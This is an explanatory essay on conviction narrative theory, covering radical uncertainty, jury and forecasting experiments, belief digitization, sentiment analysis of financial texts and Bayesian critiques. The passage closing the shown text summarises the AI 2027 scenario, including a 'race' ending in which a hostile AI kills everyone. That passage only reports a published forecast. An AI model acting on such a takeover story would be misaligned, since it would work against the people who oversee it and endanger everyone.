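# Conviction narrative theory: how people act on stories when probabilities are unavailable

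## What problem is conviction narrative theory meant to solve?

Conviction narrative theory is a psychological account of how people make decisions when they cannot list the possible outcomes or assign probabilities to them. According to the theory, they adopt a story that explains their situation, imagine where an action would lead if the story were true, and act if what they imagine moves them strongly enough.

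The chief executive of a toaster company is deciding whether to make blenders as well. *Conviction Narrative Theory* (Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett, 2023) uses her case to show where the textbook method of deciding runs into trouble. Under that method, she first lists what could happen. Her engineers might fail to build a blender, they might build one the company cannot sell, or the product might succeed. She gives each possibility a starting probability, say 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. As evidence comes in from prototypes and focus groups, she revises these probabilities with Bayes' theorem, the rule for how far evidence should shift a belief.

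Her list is too short. A competitor might enter the blender market, a regulator might block the expansion, or the engineers might produce a machine that works but is no better than anyone else's. She would also find it hard to justify choosing 0.4 over 0.2 or 0.7. She could look up how often engineering teams fail, but nobody has designed this product before, and it is not obvious which other teams she should count. If a focus group complains about the prototype, she needs to know how likely those complaints would be if the blender were going to succeed, and how likely if it were going to fail, before she can use that evidence. The launch's success also depends on the marketing team, word of mouth and what retailers expect, so she has to chain many such guesses together, and the arbitrariness of each one carries over into the next.

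Executives still make such decisions. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this one would start from her view of what sort of company she runs. She might think it ossified, complacent or innovative, and each view would lead her to imagine a blender launch going differently.

### Risk and radical uncertainty

Under *risk*, a person knows the possible outcomes and can give each a probability, as a roulette player can. Under *radical uncertainty*, she cannot list all the outcomes, or cannot give them meaningful probabilities. The economist Frank Knight drew a similar distinction in 1921, but people usually quote John Maynard Keynes. His article *The General Theory of Employment* (1937) contrasts roulette with the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead, and the obsolescence of a new invention. About the last three, he wrote, "We simply do not know."

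Keynes seems to have treated uncertainty as a matter of degree, though, since he thought life expectancy only slightly uncertain and the weather moderately so. He also saw that people have to act despite their ignorance, so they behave as if they had done the calculation. He thought they managed this by relying on conventions. They treat the present as a better guide to the future than experience warrants, assume that current prices already reflect a correct view of what is coming, and copy the majority. He added that a view of the future with so little basis can change suddenly and violently.

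In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), the economists John Kay and Mervyn King group an insurer's actuarial tables with the roulette wheel, as cases where probabilities can be calculated. Their best-known example of a case where they can't is the invention of the wheel, in a passage that Johnson and colleagues chose as their epigraph. Before the wheel existed, nobody could discuss the probability that someone would invent it, because describing it would have meant inventing it, and once it had been invented, the uncertainty was gone.

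The wheel is an extreme case because nobody could have put it on a list of possible outcomes. In a summary of the book written early in the coronavirus pandemic, Kay said that the pandemic was different because many people had expected one. He still thought it senseless to ask for the probability that a pandemic would break out in Wuhan in December 2019. This claim is easier to dispute than the one about the wheel, since many theorists, beginning with Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, have held that a rational person can always assign a probability to an event she can describe.

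Johnson and colleagues trace radical uncertainty partly to the world and partly to the limits of the people in it. Processes in the world change. A virus mutates, for example, so the death rate observed last season does not settle how dangerous the virus will be in six months. People also make choices that others cannot predict, and a single choice can matter a great deal, as Vladimir Putin's decision to invade Ukraine did. New technology is similarly hard to foresee because it depends on what particular individuals happen to think of.

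People need a model of a situation to estimate probabilities. To turn market research into a chance of success, the toaster executive needs an account of how blender markets work. If she does not know which account is right, the same research will support different estimates, and she cannot be sure that she has even thought of the right one. Similarly, a health official who faces a new cluster of infections may suspect a returning resident, a tourist, a superspreader event or a new variant. The official can test each of these explanations but cannot test whether the list is complete.

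Johnson and colleagues also count limits of attention, memory and calculation as a source of radical uncertainty. This seems to be a different sort of claim, because a calculation too long for anyone to finish may still have an answer, and a defender of probability can say that people approximate it. When the model is unknown or the hypotheses can't all be listed, it is doubtful that there is an answer to approximate, and the case against probability depends mostly on these two problems.

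### Fuzzy evaluation

Even if the executive had her probabilities, she would still have to judge how good or bad each outcome was. Money gives a company a rough common scale, so the difficulty is easier to see in a personal choice. Johnson and colleagues use the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of choosing between careers as a clarinettist and as a lawyer. Music offers more self-expression, but law offers more opportunity to improve the world, and neither career is clearly better.

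The two careers are not exactly tied, because a small raise would not settle the choice between them. If the clarinettist's salary rose by 1 per cent, the new job would clearly be better than the old clarinet job. If the old job had tied with law, the new one would have to be better than law too, but it is not clearly better. The two careers are good in ways that are hard to place on a single scale. A defender of the single scale might answer that the chooser has not worked out her preferences yet. Johnson and colleagues doubt that more information would help her much, since she already has good arguments for both careers.

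They call this difficulty of scoring outcomes on one scale *fuzzy evaluation*, and they include changing values in it. A couple deciding whether to have a first child must choose before parenthood alters what they care about. Even if they could predict their later values, it is unclear why those values should govern their choice now.

### Beliefs, values and a burglar

Johnson and colleagues argue that any theory of choice has to explain two things. The first, which they call the *mediation problem*, is what form beliefs about what will happen take in the mind. Facts about the world guide action only after the mind has turned them into such beliefs, in a form that the rest of the decision can use. The second, the *combination problem*, is how these beliefs combine with values, meaning how much each outcome matters, to produce an action.

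Expected utility theory, the standard account in economics, has a neat answer to both. Beliefs take the form of probabilities, and multiplication combines them with values. Johnson and colleagues illustrate it with a burglar standing outside a house. He puts his chance of capture at 0.2 and his chance of getting away at 0.8. Capture would be worth −8 to him and escape +3, in arbitrary units of utility. He multiplies each value by its probability and adds the results:

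0.2 × (−8) + 0.8 × 3 = −1.6 + 2.4 = +0.8

If going home counts as zero, burglary comes out ahead and he breaks in.

The arithmetic is sound, but the burglar has to estimate each figure. The 0.2 summarizes everything he knows about police patrols, his own skill and whether anyone is at home. The −8 combines prison, financial loss and disgrace, and the +3 is the value of his new wealth less any guilt he might feel. Modest changes to these figures reverse the result. If his chance of capture is 0.3 instead of 0.2, the sum comes to −0.3 and he should go home. He should also go home if the chance is still 0.2 but guilt lowers the value of a successful burglary below +2. If he cannot say whether his risk is nearer 0.2 or 0.3, he cannot use the calculation to decide.

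Behavioural economics, which studies how real people depart from this ideal, faces the same difficulty. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, for instance, describes people who give too much or too little weight to probabilities, so it still requires probabilities. Johnson and colleagues argue that under radical uncertainty there are none.

Conviction narrative theory is a rival to expected utility theory as a psychological account of decisions, but it need not conflict with the mathematics. In a commentary on Johnson and colleagues' article, Ford and Kay pointed out that the formal theory of expected utility makes no assumptions about psychology. Johnson and colleagues accept this, but reply that economists and policymakers have often treated the expected utility calculation as a description of how people decide. They cite Gary Becker's 1968 economic theory of crime, in which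 a person offends if the expected utility of the crime exceeds what he could get by spending his time otherwise.

Conviction narrative theory replaces the probability with a *narrative*, which here means a mental representation that combines causes, time order, analogies, and good or bad value. It replaces the weighted sum with the person's emotional reaction to the future the narrative leads her to imagine.

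### From fund managers to a general theory

David Tuckett, a psychoanalyst at University College London, came to these ideas through finance. In 2007 and 2011 he interviewed 52 asset managers, who must invest large sums in companies whose future value they cannot calculate. In *Irreducible Uncertainty and its Implications*, Tuckett (2013) used the term "conviction narratives" for the stories such managers use to make an investment attractive and hold off their doubts. He took from Keynes the question of how people manage to act at all when they do not know the consequences of what they do. He argued that economists model only doubt about whether a well-defined statement is true. Drawing on David Lane and Robert Maxfield, he added that investors must also decide what their information means and allow for a future that may contain kinds of things that do not exist yet.

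The financial crisis of 2008 broadened the problem that the project addressed. In *Uncertainty, Decision Science, and Policy Making*, Tuckett, Mandel and colleagues (2015) quoted Jean-Claude Trichet, who said as president of the European Central Bank that policymakers had "felt abandoned by conventional tools". Tuckett and his colleagues blamed models in which decision-makers already know how the economy works. They made the same criticism of behavioural economics, which typically studies choices among gambles with known odds. The failure of those models in 2008 is a reason to look for another theory of choice, but it does not show that the theory should centre on stories. Tuckett and his colleagues presented their paper as a manifesto for research.

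Tuckett and Nikolic (2017) then set out the full theory in *The role of conviction and narrative in decision-making under radical uncertainty*. They contrasted a standard laboratory task, betting on the proportions of coloured beans in an urn, with that of a fund manager who had to judge whether a construction company's accounting troubles were over. The bettor may know little about the urn, but the possible outcomes are limited because it holds only beans.

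The 2023 article extended the theory from finance and policy to everyday decisions such as divorce and career choice, and broke it down into twelve propositions. It appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which prints commentaries alongside its main articles, and 27 sets of commentators responded, from fields including economics, psychiatry and literature. As far as Johnson and colleagues could tell, all of them accepted that narrative thinking is crucial to human decisions. The commentators were deeply divided over whether radical uncertainty exists.

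### Jurors and viral stories

The broad agreement about narrative stems partly from work in the 1980s by the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie. They proposed a *story model*, in which a juror builds a causal story of what happened instead of weighing evidence item by item. The juror then learns from the judge which verdicts are available and picks the one that best fits the story. Their first interviews could not establish that the story came before the decision, because a juror might have settled on a verdict and then built a story to justify it.

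For *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, Pennington and Hastie (1987) played 130 college students a recorded summary of a real murder trial, with 50 statements for the prosecution followed by 50 for the defence. All the students heard the same evidence, but each side's statements followed either the order of the original events (story order) or the order in which witnesses had testified (witness order). When only the prosecution's evidence was in story order, 78 per cent of the students chose a guilty verdict, compared with 31 per cent when only the defence's was. The figure was 59 per cent with both sides in story order and 63 per cent with both in witness order.

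Since only the order changed, the result is good evidence that the ease of building a story affects the verdict, at least for student jurors and this one trial. But a juror has an easier task than the toaster executive, because the events are over and the judge supplies the options. Hastie and Pennington also acknowledged, in *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, that they had not studied cases that provoke prejudice or strong emotion. Conviction narrative theory keeps the causal story and adds two things the juror could mostly do without: an imagined future and a feeling about it strong enough to start and sustain an action.

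In *Narrative Economics* (2019), the economist Robert Shiller studied how stories spread through a population, tracking them by counting phrases in books and newspapers. One of his cases, which Johnson and colleagues retell, is the old fear that machines destroy jobs, which he traces from Aristotle to present-day worries about artificial intelligence. The phrase "labor-saving machinery" peaked in books during the depression of the 1870s and again in the years before the Great Depression, and "technological unemployment" spread in the 1930s. Shiller argues that when such a story goes viral, it changes what people expect and so changes the economy.

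Conviction narrative theory tries to explain how someone who has heard a story comes to spend less or change jobs. Phrase counts measure only how far the story has spread. In this account, people pick up fragments of a *shared narrative*, the elements of a story that members of a group have in common, and use them to explain their own circumstances and imagine what would follow from a choice.

Johnson and colleagues compare their theory to a car, whose inventor deserves credit for connecting the parts, not for the wheels or the carburettor. The jury experiment tested only one part of the theory. The connections from a story to an imagined future, and from there to a feeling and an act, need separate evidence.

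## What does the evidence show?

Conviction narrative theory is largely about what happens in a person's mind between learning something and acting on it. Nobody can observe this directly, so the researchers who developed the theory have gathered indirect evidence. They have asked professional investors to explain their decisions, varied the information that volunteers use to make forecasts, and counted emotional words in financial texts.

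### The money managers' accounts

Tuckett asked his 52 asset managers for accounts of particular decisions to buy or sell. One of them, whom Tuckett and Nikolic call Tristan Cooper, was the fund manager in their construction-company example. The company's shares had fallen after a subsidiary disclosed accounting irregularities. Cooper visited the chief financial officer, liked his explanation, and bought shares, reasoning that a company worth 2 billion euros could survive a single loss of 60 million. Six months later the company disclosed a second irregularity, of about 50 million. By Cooper's earlier reasoning this hardly mattered, but he saw other investors selling and sold too, when the shares were down about 14 per cent. The shares later regained everything they had lost.

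Cooper's confidence collapsed while his calculation stayed much the same, and the theory is meant to explain episodes like this. But he told the story knowing that the shares had recovered. If the company had gone bankrupt, he might have described the same sale as good judgement.

Independent coders looked for common themes in 165 accounts of purchases from the 2007 interviews. According to Johnson and colleagues, 45 per cent of the accounts featured something attractive that the manager had spotted through exceptional ability or effort, and 39 per cent an exceptional opportunity in the company or its sector. Reassuring themes were also common, with limits to how badly things could turn out in 27 per cent of accounts and proven, reliable management in 26 per cent. Managers mentioned keeping their own emotions under control in 11 per cent, and a company's market power in 10 per cent.

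A separate analysis counted managers instead of purchases and found that 90 per cent had told at least one "attractor" story, which creates excitement about a gain. It also found that 88 per cent had told at least one "doubt-repelling" story, which raises a worry and then answers it. These percentages probably describe the 40 managers interviewed in 2011. Tuckett gave similar figures for that group in 2013 and added that about seven in ten had told both kinds of story.

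Shares this high are to be expected, because people who have just bought something can usually say what they liked about it and why their worries did not stop them. An investor who had calculated an expected return could give the same reasons. A comparison with decisions made under known odds, such as an insurer's, would help show whether people tell such stories only under uncertainty. Tuckett and Nikolic say that the interviews do not validate the theory, and use them only to describe the task that managers face.

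### Could the stories come afterwards?

In his commentary on Johnson and colleagues' article, the behavioural scientist Nick Chater accepts that people constantly tell stories, but suspects that they make them up on the spot when they need to justify their actions to themselves or others.

He argues that stories are not the basic units of knowledge, based on what a given kind of mental representation can hold. Someone who thinks that London is west of Tokyo, Tokyo west of San Francisco, and San Francisco west of London cannot be reading this off a flat mental map, because no flat map could show it. Similarly, if stories were the basic units of knowledge, people should struggle with stories that do not hold together, but they often fail to notice. Many readers of *The Big Sleep* overlook a murder that Raymond Chandler himself could not explain. When asked how many of each animal Moses took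 onto the ark, people often answer "two", although the ark was Noah's.

Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett concede much of this in their reply to the commentators, *Narratives, Probabilities, and the Currency of Thought*. They agree that the building blocks of knowledge are smaller than stories, and that people sometimes assemble a story on the spot. They even cite a finding that seems to support Chater's argument: people believe that wine causes sleep and sleep causes dreaming, but not that wine causes dreaming.

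The theory's proponents argue that stories can shape decisions as well as justify them afterwards. The belief that bees sting, for example, is a reason to avoid a hive rather than an excuse invented later. People can also remember a story and revise it when acting on it goes badly. Even a justification can affect a choice, because someone who expects to have to give one may choose differently. The proponents' main evidence, though, comes from experiments in which changing the causes or the timing in a problem changes people's later judgements.

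This reasonably answers the claim that stories never guide decisions, but it does not establish that Cooper's story guided his. Notes he wrote before buying would be better evidence than an interview afterwards. Without such records, the argument depends mostly on the experiments.

### Forecasting from company news

Johnson and Tuckett (2018), in *Asymmetric Use of Information About Past and Future*, recruited 225 Americans online and analysed the answers of the 185 who passed a memory check. About half owned financial assets. Each participant read about four fictitious companies, such as a software firm with shares at $56, and forecast the share price. They then learned that good or bad news about the company had come out an hour before that price was quoted, and forecast again.

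The timing matters because, in standard financial theory, share prices quickly reflect public news. The $56 price already reflected the announcement, so good and bad news should have led to the same forecast. In real markets, however, prices tend to drift in the direction of the news for a few weeks or months, perhaps by 2 per cent, and then drift back. Participants who had learned this pattern would have forecast a gap between good and bad news after two weeks but not after a year. Johnson and Tuckett expected the gap to last, because a happy development in a story makes a happy ending more likely.

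| Average forecast | One day | Two weeks | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without news | +1.7% | +4.3% | +8.7% |
| After good news | +6.0% | +10.3% | +16.1% |
| After bad news | −2.8% | −4.5% | −5.9% |

The gap grew from 14.8 percentage points at two weeks to 22 at one year. (Johnson and colleagues' 2023 article gives the two-week forecasts as +10.1 and −5.9 per cent. The second figure is probably a slip, since it matches the one-year forecast in the original.)

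These results are strong evidence that amateurs do not forecast as standard financial theory says they should. They are weaker evidence that amateurs use stories to forecast, because a participant who simply thought that good companies' share prices go up and bad companies' go down would have given much the same answers.

Johnson and Tuckett's second test came closer to storytelling. Some of the news was about the past quarter's results and some was about expectations for the next quarter. If people are trying to guess how a story ends, news about the future should affect their forecasts more than news about the past. Good news had this effect. The average one-year forecast was +17.5 per cent when the news was about the future and +14.7 per cent when it was about the past. With bad news there was no reliable difference (−6.1 per cent for the future, −5.7 per cent for the past). Johnson and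 Tuckett suggest that participants were reluctant to forecast steeper falls after only moderately bad news, especially in a rising market. Even the result for good news has a simpler explanation. Anyone who doesn't realise that the price already reflects the news could sensibly think next quarter's sales more relevant than last quarter's.

In *Narrative Expectations in Financial Forecasting*, Johnson and Tuckett (2021) also studied investment choices. The news changed how participants allocated their investments, and their emotional reactions to it accounted for part of the change. The effects were broadly similar at every level of expertise, including among professional financial analysts. The role of emotion is relevant to the theory's claim that feelings about an imagined future move people to act. But good news can make someone both optimistic and excited, so an experiment that varies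 only the news cannot easily show that the excitement itself affected the choice.

### Explained and random price changes

Johnson and colleagues summarize another set of experiments, in which participants read that a company's share price had recently risen or fallen. Some got no explanation, some got an internal one, such as an ill-considered change of management, and some got an external one, such as a market crash. Participants more strongly expected the price to keep moving in the same direction when they had an explanation, and this expectation was strongest when the explanation was internal.

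In a follow-up, some participants were told that the change was random. They still expected the trend to continue, though less than people who had no explanation. Participants treated unexplained rises almost as if they had a real cause, and unexplained falls more like noise. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this asymmetry could contribute to price bubbles, since rises would encourage further rises more than falls would encourage further falls.

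The difference between internal and external causes fits the theory well, because the price change was the same and only its cause differed. It is less clear why people extrapolate from a change they know to be random. They may be supplying a story of their own, or just extending the trend. In a further experiment, participants extended the trend when prices had moved steadily in one direction, but many expected a reversal when prices had already reversed once or had jumped after a long stable period. This counts against the idea that people always extend the trend. The 2023 article reports the direction of all these effects but not their size.

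### Digitization

Suppose, in an invented example, that a new policy has a 75 per cent chance of going ahead. It would cut share prices by 8 per cent, and without it they would stay where they are. An investor who averages over the two possibilities expects

0.75 × (−8) + 0.25 × 0 = −6 per cent.

An investor who *digitizes* treats the likelier possibility as certain and ignores the other, so she expects −8 per cent. If prices would rise by 4 per cent should the policy fail, the average becomes −5 per cent, but she still expects −8. An experimenter can therefore detect digitization by changing the outcome of the less likely possibility and checking whether forecasts change.

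Johnson and Hill (2017), in *Belief Digitization in Economic Prediction*, studied four groups of online volunteers, 400 people in all. In one version, participants read that a foreign government had a 70 per cent chance of raising public spending and a 30 per cent chance of cutting it. They also read whether each policy was likely to push up the American stock market, and then forecast the market's level in three months. The analysis of this version covered 91 people.

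When neither policy was likely to help the market, participants forecast an average rise of 0.33 per cent. When the likelier policy would help, they forecast 3.57 per cent. When only the less likely policy would help, they forecast 0.37 per cent, almost the same as when neither would. Johnson and Hill calculated that people who gave the less likely policy's 30 per cent chance its proper weight would have forecast about 1.75 per cent.

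Participants may have thought the question asked for the single most likely outcome. In the invented example that is −8 per cent, so anyone who read the question that way would be right to give that figure. Johnson and Hill reply that nearly everyone would have had to read it that way to produce their result. Their first two experiments seem to provide a better answer. Participants estimated the probability that prices would rise, which the less likely policy should affect however they read the question, but it again had no detectable effect. However, they thought the more likely policy had about an 82 per cent chance, so ignoring the alternative was a smaller mistake. The shortfall from the correct answer was statistically clear in only one of the two experiments.

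The effect also appears outside finance. In *Belief Digitization*, Johnson, Merchant and Keil (2022) found it across eight studies in which participants said that the less plausible of two hypotheses might be true, then ignored it when making predictions. *Cognitive uncertainty*, an economic study of lotteries, inference and forecasting, finds that people who are unsure how to solve a problem give answers too close to a middle option. People who digitize beliefs make the opposite error, treating a 70 per cent chance as certain. It would be useful to know which kinds of problem produce each error.

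*Compressed Beliefs* (Zihlmann, 2026) shows that the beliefs people report also shift with a default built into the question, even when that default is uninformative. Johnson and Tuckett's participants answered on a slider centred on the current price, so the exact size of their forecasts is not very reliable. The difference between their forecasts after good and bad news is more reliable, because everyone used the same slider.

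### Evidence from stated odds

Johnson and Hill's experiment is odd support for a theory of radical uncertainty, because the participants knew both possible policies and had odds for each, which made their task one of risk. Johnson and colleagues say that the theory explains little about decisions under risk, and they leave open whether people use a different mental mechanism for them.

The experiment supports one part of the theory, that people work out the consequences of a single possibility at a time, but it does not test the rest. People could ignore the 30 per cent chance simply because one possibility is easier to think about than two, without having a story about the foreign government or any feelings about it. Still, if people do not average when given the odds, they seem even less likely to do so when they would have to invent the odds first. This is a problem for the view that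 people routinely carry probabilities through a chain of reasoning.

The versions without stated odds are a little closer to everyday decisions, since participants had to judge for themselves which policy was more likely. But the experimenters still supplied the complete list of policies and what each would do, while the toaster executive has to come up with both herself.

### One story or several

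Fritz Breithaupt and three colleagues, who study how people understand stories, disagree with the theory's claim that people settle on a single story. In their commentary on Johnson and colleagues' article, they imagine a widow who hears a noise downstairs at night. It might be a burglar or her lover arriving unannounced. If she settles on one explanation, she will either swing a baseball bat or run to hug whoever is there, and either could be a terrible mistake. They argue that people keep several explanations open and are better off doing so.

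Breithaupt and his colleagues draw their evidence mostly from readers. Suspense depends on readers imagining both the outcome they fear and the one they hope for. Readers also keep what might have happened available in memory, separately from what did happen. Breithaupt and his colleagues acknowledge that people may not make decisions the way they follow fiction.

Johnson and colleagues reply that they never meant that people consider only one future. They think people can imagine several in turn, compare them and provisionally adopt one, but typically cannot hold several at once and weight each by its probability. They add that when two possibilities implied different futures, participants ignored the less likely one when making predictions but were less confident in those predictions. A person might therefore act on one story while remaining ready to change her mind, which the theory calls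 an *integrated state*.

This removes much of the disagreement, because a reader can remember an alternative without averaging over it. The widow is still a difficult case. She could go downstairs with the bat and call out before doing anything else, which makes sense only if both explanations shape the same action. Johnson and colleagues accept that people hedge in this way and leave the details to future research.

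The known exceptions to digitization also support Breithaupt's view. People are more likely to take a less likely possibility into account when it involves danger or a moral violation. There is also some evidence that expertise helps, although Johnson and Hill found no such benefit from investing experience. Many of the decisions the theory is meant to explain, such as how to respond to a pandemic, involve danger, so an experiment about a foreign budget may understate how much people consider less likely possibilities when the stakes are high.

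### Excitement and anxiety in financial texts

If investors need more excitement than anxiety in order to act, the balance between the two in what they read and write might help to predict the economy. Tuckett and his collaborators measure that balance with *relative sentiment*:

relative sentiment = (approach words − avoidance words) ÷ all words

Approach words, such as "excited" and "ideal", suggest feelings that draw a person towards an action. Avoidance words, such as "threatening" and "eroding", suggest feelings that hold her back. For example, a 1,000-word article with 12 approach words and 7 avoidance words would score 0.005.

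Nyman, Kapadia and Tuckett (2021), in *News and Narratives in Financial Systems*, applied such measures to large collections of financial text. Johnson and colleagues describe these as internal Bank of England commentary (2000 to 2010), brokers' research reports (2010 to 2013) and Reuters news (1996 to 2014). Sentiment in the sources moved closely together. It showed exuberance building before the 2008 financial crisis and then collapsing, and it helped predict other common indicators of sentiment.

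Johnson and colleagues also write that shocks to sentiment in Britain had negative effects on industrial production, employment and the stock market for nearly 20 months. They presumably mean shocks that lowered sentiment. They do not say how large the effects were, so their economic importance is hard to judge.

Nyman and his co-authors also looked at whether everyone was telling the same story. They used a program to group articles by topic and measured how concentrated the articles were on the same topics over time. Before the crisis, articles increasingly converged on topics with a lot of excitement and little anxiety. This fits a market-wide version of what the theory calls a *divided state*, in which people stay confident enough to act by shutting out their doubts.

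A smaller study concerned Fannie Mae, the American mortgage-finance company. Tuckett expected that, before the crisis, news about the company would become more excited, or less anxious, regardless of economic fundamentals. From 2005 to mid-2007, sentiment in the news rose along with Fannie Mae's share price but stopped tracking an index of house prices. Tuckett and Nikolic add that avoidance words became scarcer even after news of trouble in the housing market appeared. But Tuckett stated this expectation in 2013, after the outcome was known. A fairer test would identify in advance companies with similar patterns of sentiment and count how many later got into trouble.

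Even an accurate forecast of the economy from sentiment would reveal little about how individuals decide. A journalist who hears that factories are losing orders may write an anxious article, and production may then fall because of the lost orders rather than anyone's anxiety. Controlling for known economic conditions helps, but journalists and brokers often learn of changes before official statistics record them. If sentiment does affect the economy, it could act through a few large lenders or through millions of households, which may decide differently.

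Relative sentiment is also a crude measure of the states that the theory describes. The formula subtracts avoidance words from approach words, although Tuckett and Nikolic themselves hold that the two kinds of feeling do not cancel each other out. An article with 30 approach words and 25 avoidance words per thousand therefore gets the same score as one with 5 approach words and no avoidance words. The first is full of mixed feelings and the second has no anxiety, which is roughly the difference between an integrated and a divided state.

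The relative sentiment formula also does not measure stories, since shuffling all the words in an article would destroy its plot without changing its score. By contrast, changing the order of the evidence in Pennington and Hastie's mock trial changed the verdicts.

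## Could probabilities do the job instead, and what follows for AI futures?

The digitization experiments suggest that people often fail to average over possibilities even when they know the odds. Some theorists still think probabilities can explain everything that conviction narrative theory explains with stories. Four of the 27 commentaries on the 2023 article argued from explicitly probabilistic theories of the mind, and a fifth defended probabilities on philosophical grounds.

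### Uncertainty about the model

In his commentary on Johnson and colleagues' article, the neuroscientist Karl Friston asks what is radical about radical uncertainty. He argues that people observe outcomes but don't know their causes, and that the purpose of Bayesian inference is to find those causes.

Friston separates uncertainty about states, parameters and models. Take the health official with a new cluster of infections. She may not know who is infected (a state), how easily the virus spreads (a parameter), or whether she is dealing with a returning traveller or a new variant (two rival models). Bayes' theorem applies to all of these. For models it reads:

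P(model | data) = P(data | model) × P(model) ÷ P(data)

Suppose she starts with a probability of 0.6 for the traveller model and 0.4 for the variant model, and the cluster then grows quickly, which had a 0.1 chance under the traveller model and 0.3 under the variant. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching chance gives 0.06 and 0.12, so the variant now has a probability of 0.12 ÷ 0.18, or two thirds.

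Friston thinks the brain approximates this calculation by minimizing a quantity called free energy:

free energy = model complexity − model accuracy

Accuracy is how well a model fits what a person observes, and complexity is how far she has to move from her earlier beliefs to make it fit. In his scheme, stories are prior beliefs about how a plan will unfold, and choosing a plan is one more inference. He adds that people cope with realistic situations, which he takes as proof that the mind can do such calculations. This assumes they cope by Bayesian inference, which is the point in dispute.

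The official's figure of two thirds depends on there being only two models. In their reply to the commentators, Johnson and colleagues say that something has to produce the candidates before Bayesian inference can choose among them, and that this process lies outside probabilistic reasoning. The official could reserve 20 per cent for "something else", but to update that figure she would have to say how likely fast growth would be in that case, which she can't do because she hasn't said what the "something else" is.

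Friston mentions two techniques that might help. One starts with an overly rich model and prunes the unnecessary parts, which works only if the right part was there to begin with. The other, nonparametric Bayesian statistics, lets a model add categories as data arrive and can give a probability that the next case will be of a new kind. This is a partial answer, but even if the toaster executive knew there was a 5 per cent chance of a surprise, she would still need to know what it would do to blender sales.

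Johnson and colleagues also object that Friston treats the model as unknown but fixed, whereas in an economy the model itself can change while people are learning it. A Bayesian can add a second model of how the first changes. Decades of data on mutation might support such a model for a virus, but it is hard to see what would support one for an invention nobody has thought of yet. Friston's approach therefore seems to cover more cases than Johnson and colleagues allow, but to fail in roughly the cases where Keynes said that we do not know.

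### Where candidate stories come from

The philosopher Daniel Greco, in another commentary on Johnson and colleagues' article, accepts that nobody can list every possibility but denies that this favours stories. He borrows a distinction from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a *small world*, such as a textbook problem, someone has already narrowed down the actions, outcomes and evidence. In a *grand world*, a person faces every option and every coherent hypothesis. Nobody can solve a grand-world problem with probabilities, or with stories either, because there are endlessly many possible stories.

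Greco accuses Johnson and colleagues of a double standard. They require probabilistic theories to handle the grand world, but let their own theory start after some unexplained rule of thumb has reduced the stories to a few. If the toaster executive can narrow her options to "ossified", "complacent" and "innovative", she can also put probabilities on those three. Greco admits that the numbers may be arbitrary, but points out that the same worry applies to Bayesian models of vision, which have been fruitful anyway.

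Johnson and colleagues concede that their theory doesn't explain in detail how people generate stories, but they suggest some sources. People take most of their stories ready-made from their society, family and past, and then adapt them. They also search memory for known causes of what they have seen. And they use the way smaller events nest within larger ones, as visits to particular shops do within a trip to a shopping centre. In experiments by Johnson and Frank Keil, people explaining something that happened during one small episode looked first at other small episodes within the same larger event.

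The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, also commenting on the 2023 article, gives an older example of a ready-made story. Max Weber described how employers raised hourly wages at harvest time to get more work done, but many labourers responded by working fewer hours. In Gigerenzer's reading, the labourers lived by a story in which a person earns enough and then goes home to the family, whereas Puritans, whose story made hard work a sign of salvation, would have kept working.

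Someone could just as well use all of these sources to list hypotheses and then assign probabilities to them. Greco's argument therefore succeeds against the part of the case for stories that relies on the impossibility of listing outcomes. It does not address the experimental evidence, and Greco himself says that his criticism does not affect the digitization results.

### Do people use probabilities, and should they?

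People's choices alone don't show whether they think in probabilities. As Ford and Kay pointed out, classical utility theory represents choices and does not describe the thinking behind them. Suppose the executive can bet on her blender succeeding or on drawing a red ball from an urn of 100 balls, for the same prize. If she finds the bets equally attractive when 25 balls are red, the theory assigns her a probability of 0.25 for success, whether or not she ever had that number in mind.

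Classical theory assumes that she has a settled preference between any two options, which economists call *completeness*. If she can't say which bet she prefers for anything between 15 and 45 red balls, there is no single probability to infer from her choices. Ford and Kay conclude that conviction narrative theory might explain how people form the preferences that classical theory takes for granted.

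Friston cites the complete class theorem, which makes choices even less informative. For any pattern of choices and any set of costs, there are prior beliefs that would make those choices optimal. Suppose the burglar again values capture at −8 and escape at +3. An observer can explain a break-in by assuming he put his chance of capture below 3 in 11, or about 27 per cent, and can explain his going home by assuming he put it higher. Neither choice shows that he used the theory, because either would fit it.

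Evidence about whether people *do* reason with probabilities therefore has to come from elsewhere, such as the digitization experiments. The commentators Alex Jinich-Diamant and Leonardo Christov-Moore think conviction narrative theory relies on probabilities anyway, because in it people adopt the most likely future. Johnson and colleagues reply that people can compare likelihoods without calculating them. Someone who sees one bag with many black marbles and another with few can tell which is more likely to yield a black one without having a number in mind. Johnson and colleagues are more open to a newer Bayesian idea, that the mind imagines a few sample outcomes instead of computing probabilities, and would like to see whether it can be combined with stories.

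Whether people *should* use probabilities is a separate question. Johnson and colleagues say that where there are no probabilities, nobody could be good at estimating them, and that people pressed for numbers would make up ones that had little to do with how they behaved. The researchers also criticize banks' risk models from before 2008 for leaving out events that had never happened before.

This is a good argument against treating an improvised number as a measurement, but a weaker one against using such numbers at all. A person who thinks entirely in stories may still benefit from writing down "70 per cent", because she can later check how often the things she called 70 per cent likely came true.

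### Two accounts of AI's future

Forecasts about artificial intelligence are a useful case because some forecasters attach probabilities to a story. Reading these forecasts as narratives applies the theory but doesn't test it. A published forecast contains its writers' reasons, but it doesn't record what they felt or what moved their readers to act. A forecast that tells a story can also be correct.

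*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario that starts in mid-2025. Its causal chain is a loop in which AI systems learn to write software well enough to speed up AI research, and faster research produces better systems. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary on co-author Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, the systems pass human level in mid-2027 and reach superintelligence by early 2028. China steals the leading American model along the way, and an arms race follows. The scenario then splits into a "race" ending, in which a hostile AI kills everyone, and a more hopeful "slowdown" ending.

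Kokotajlo and his co-authors compare the size of the change to the Industrial Revolution, and the difficulty of predicting it to that of predicting a third world war. But an analogy between an AI and an employee drives the plot. If an AI can do a researcher's job, a company can have as many researchers as its computers can run.

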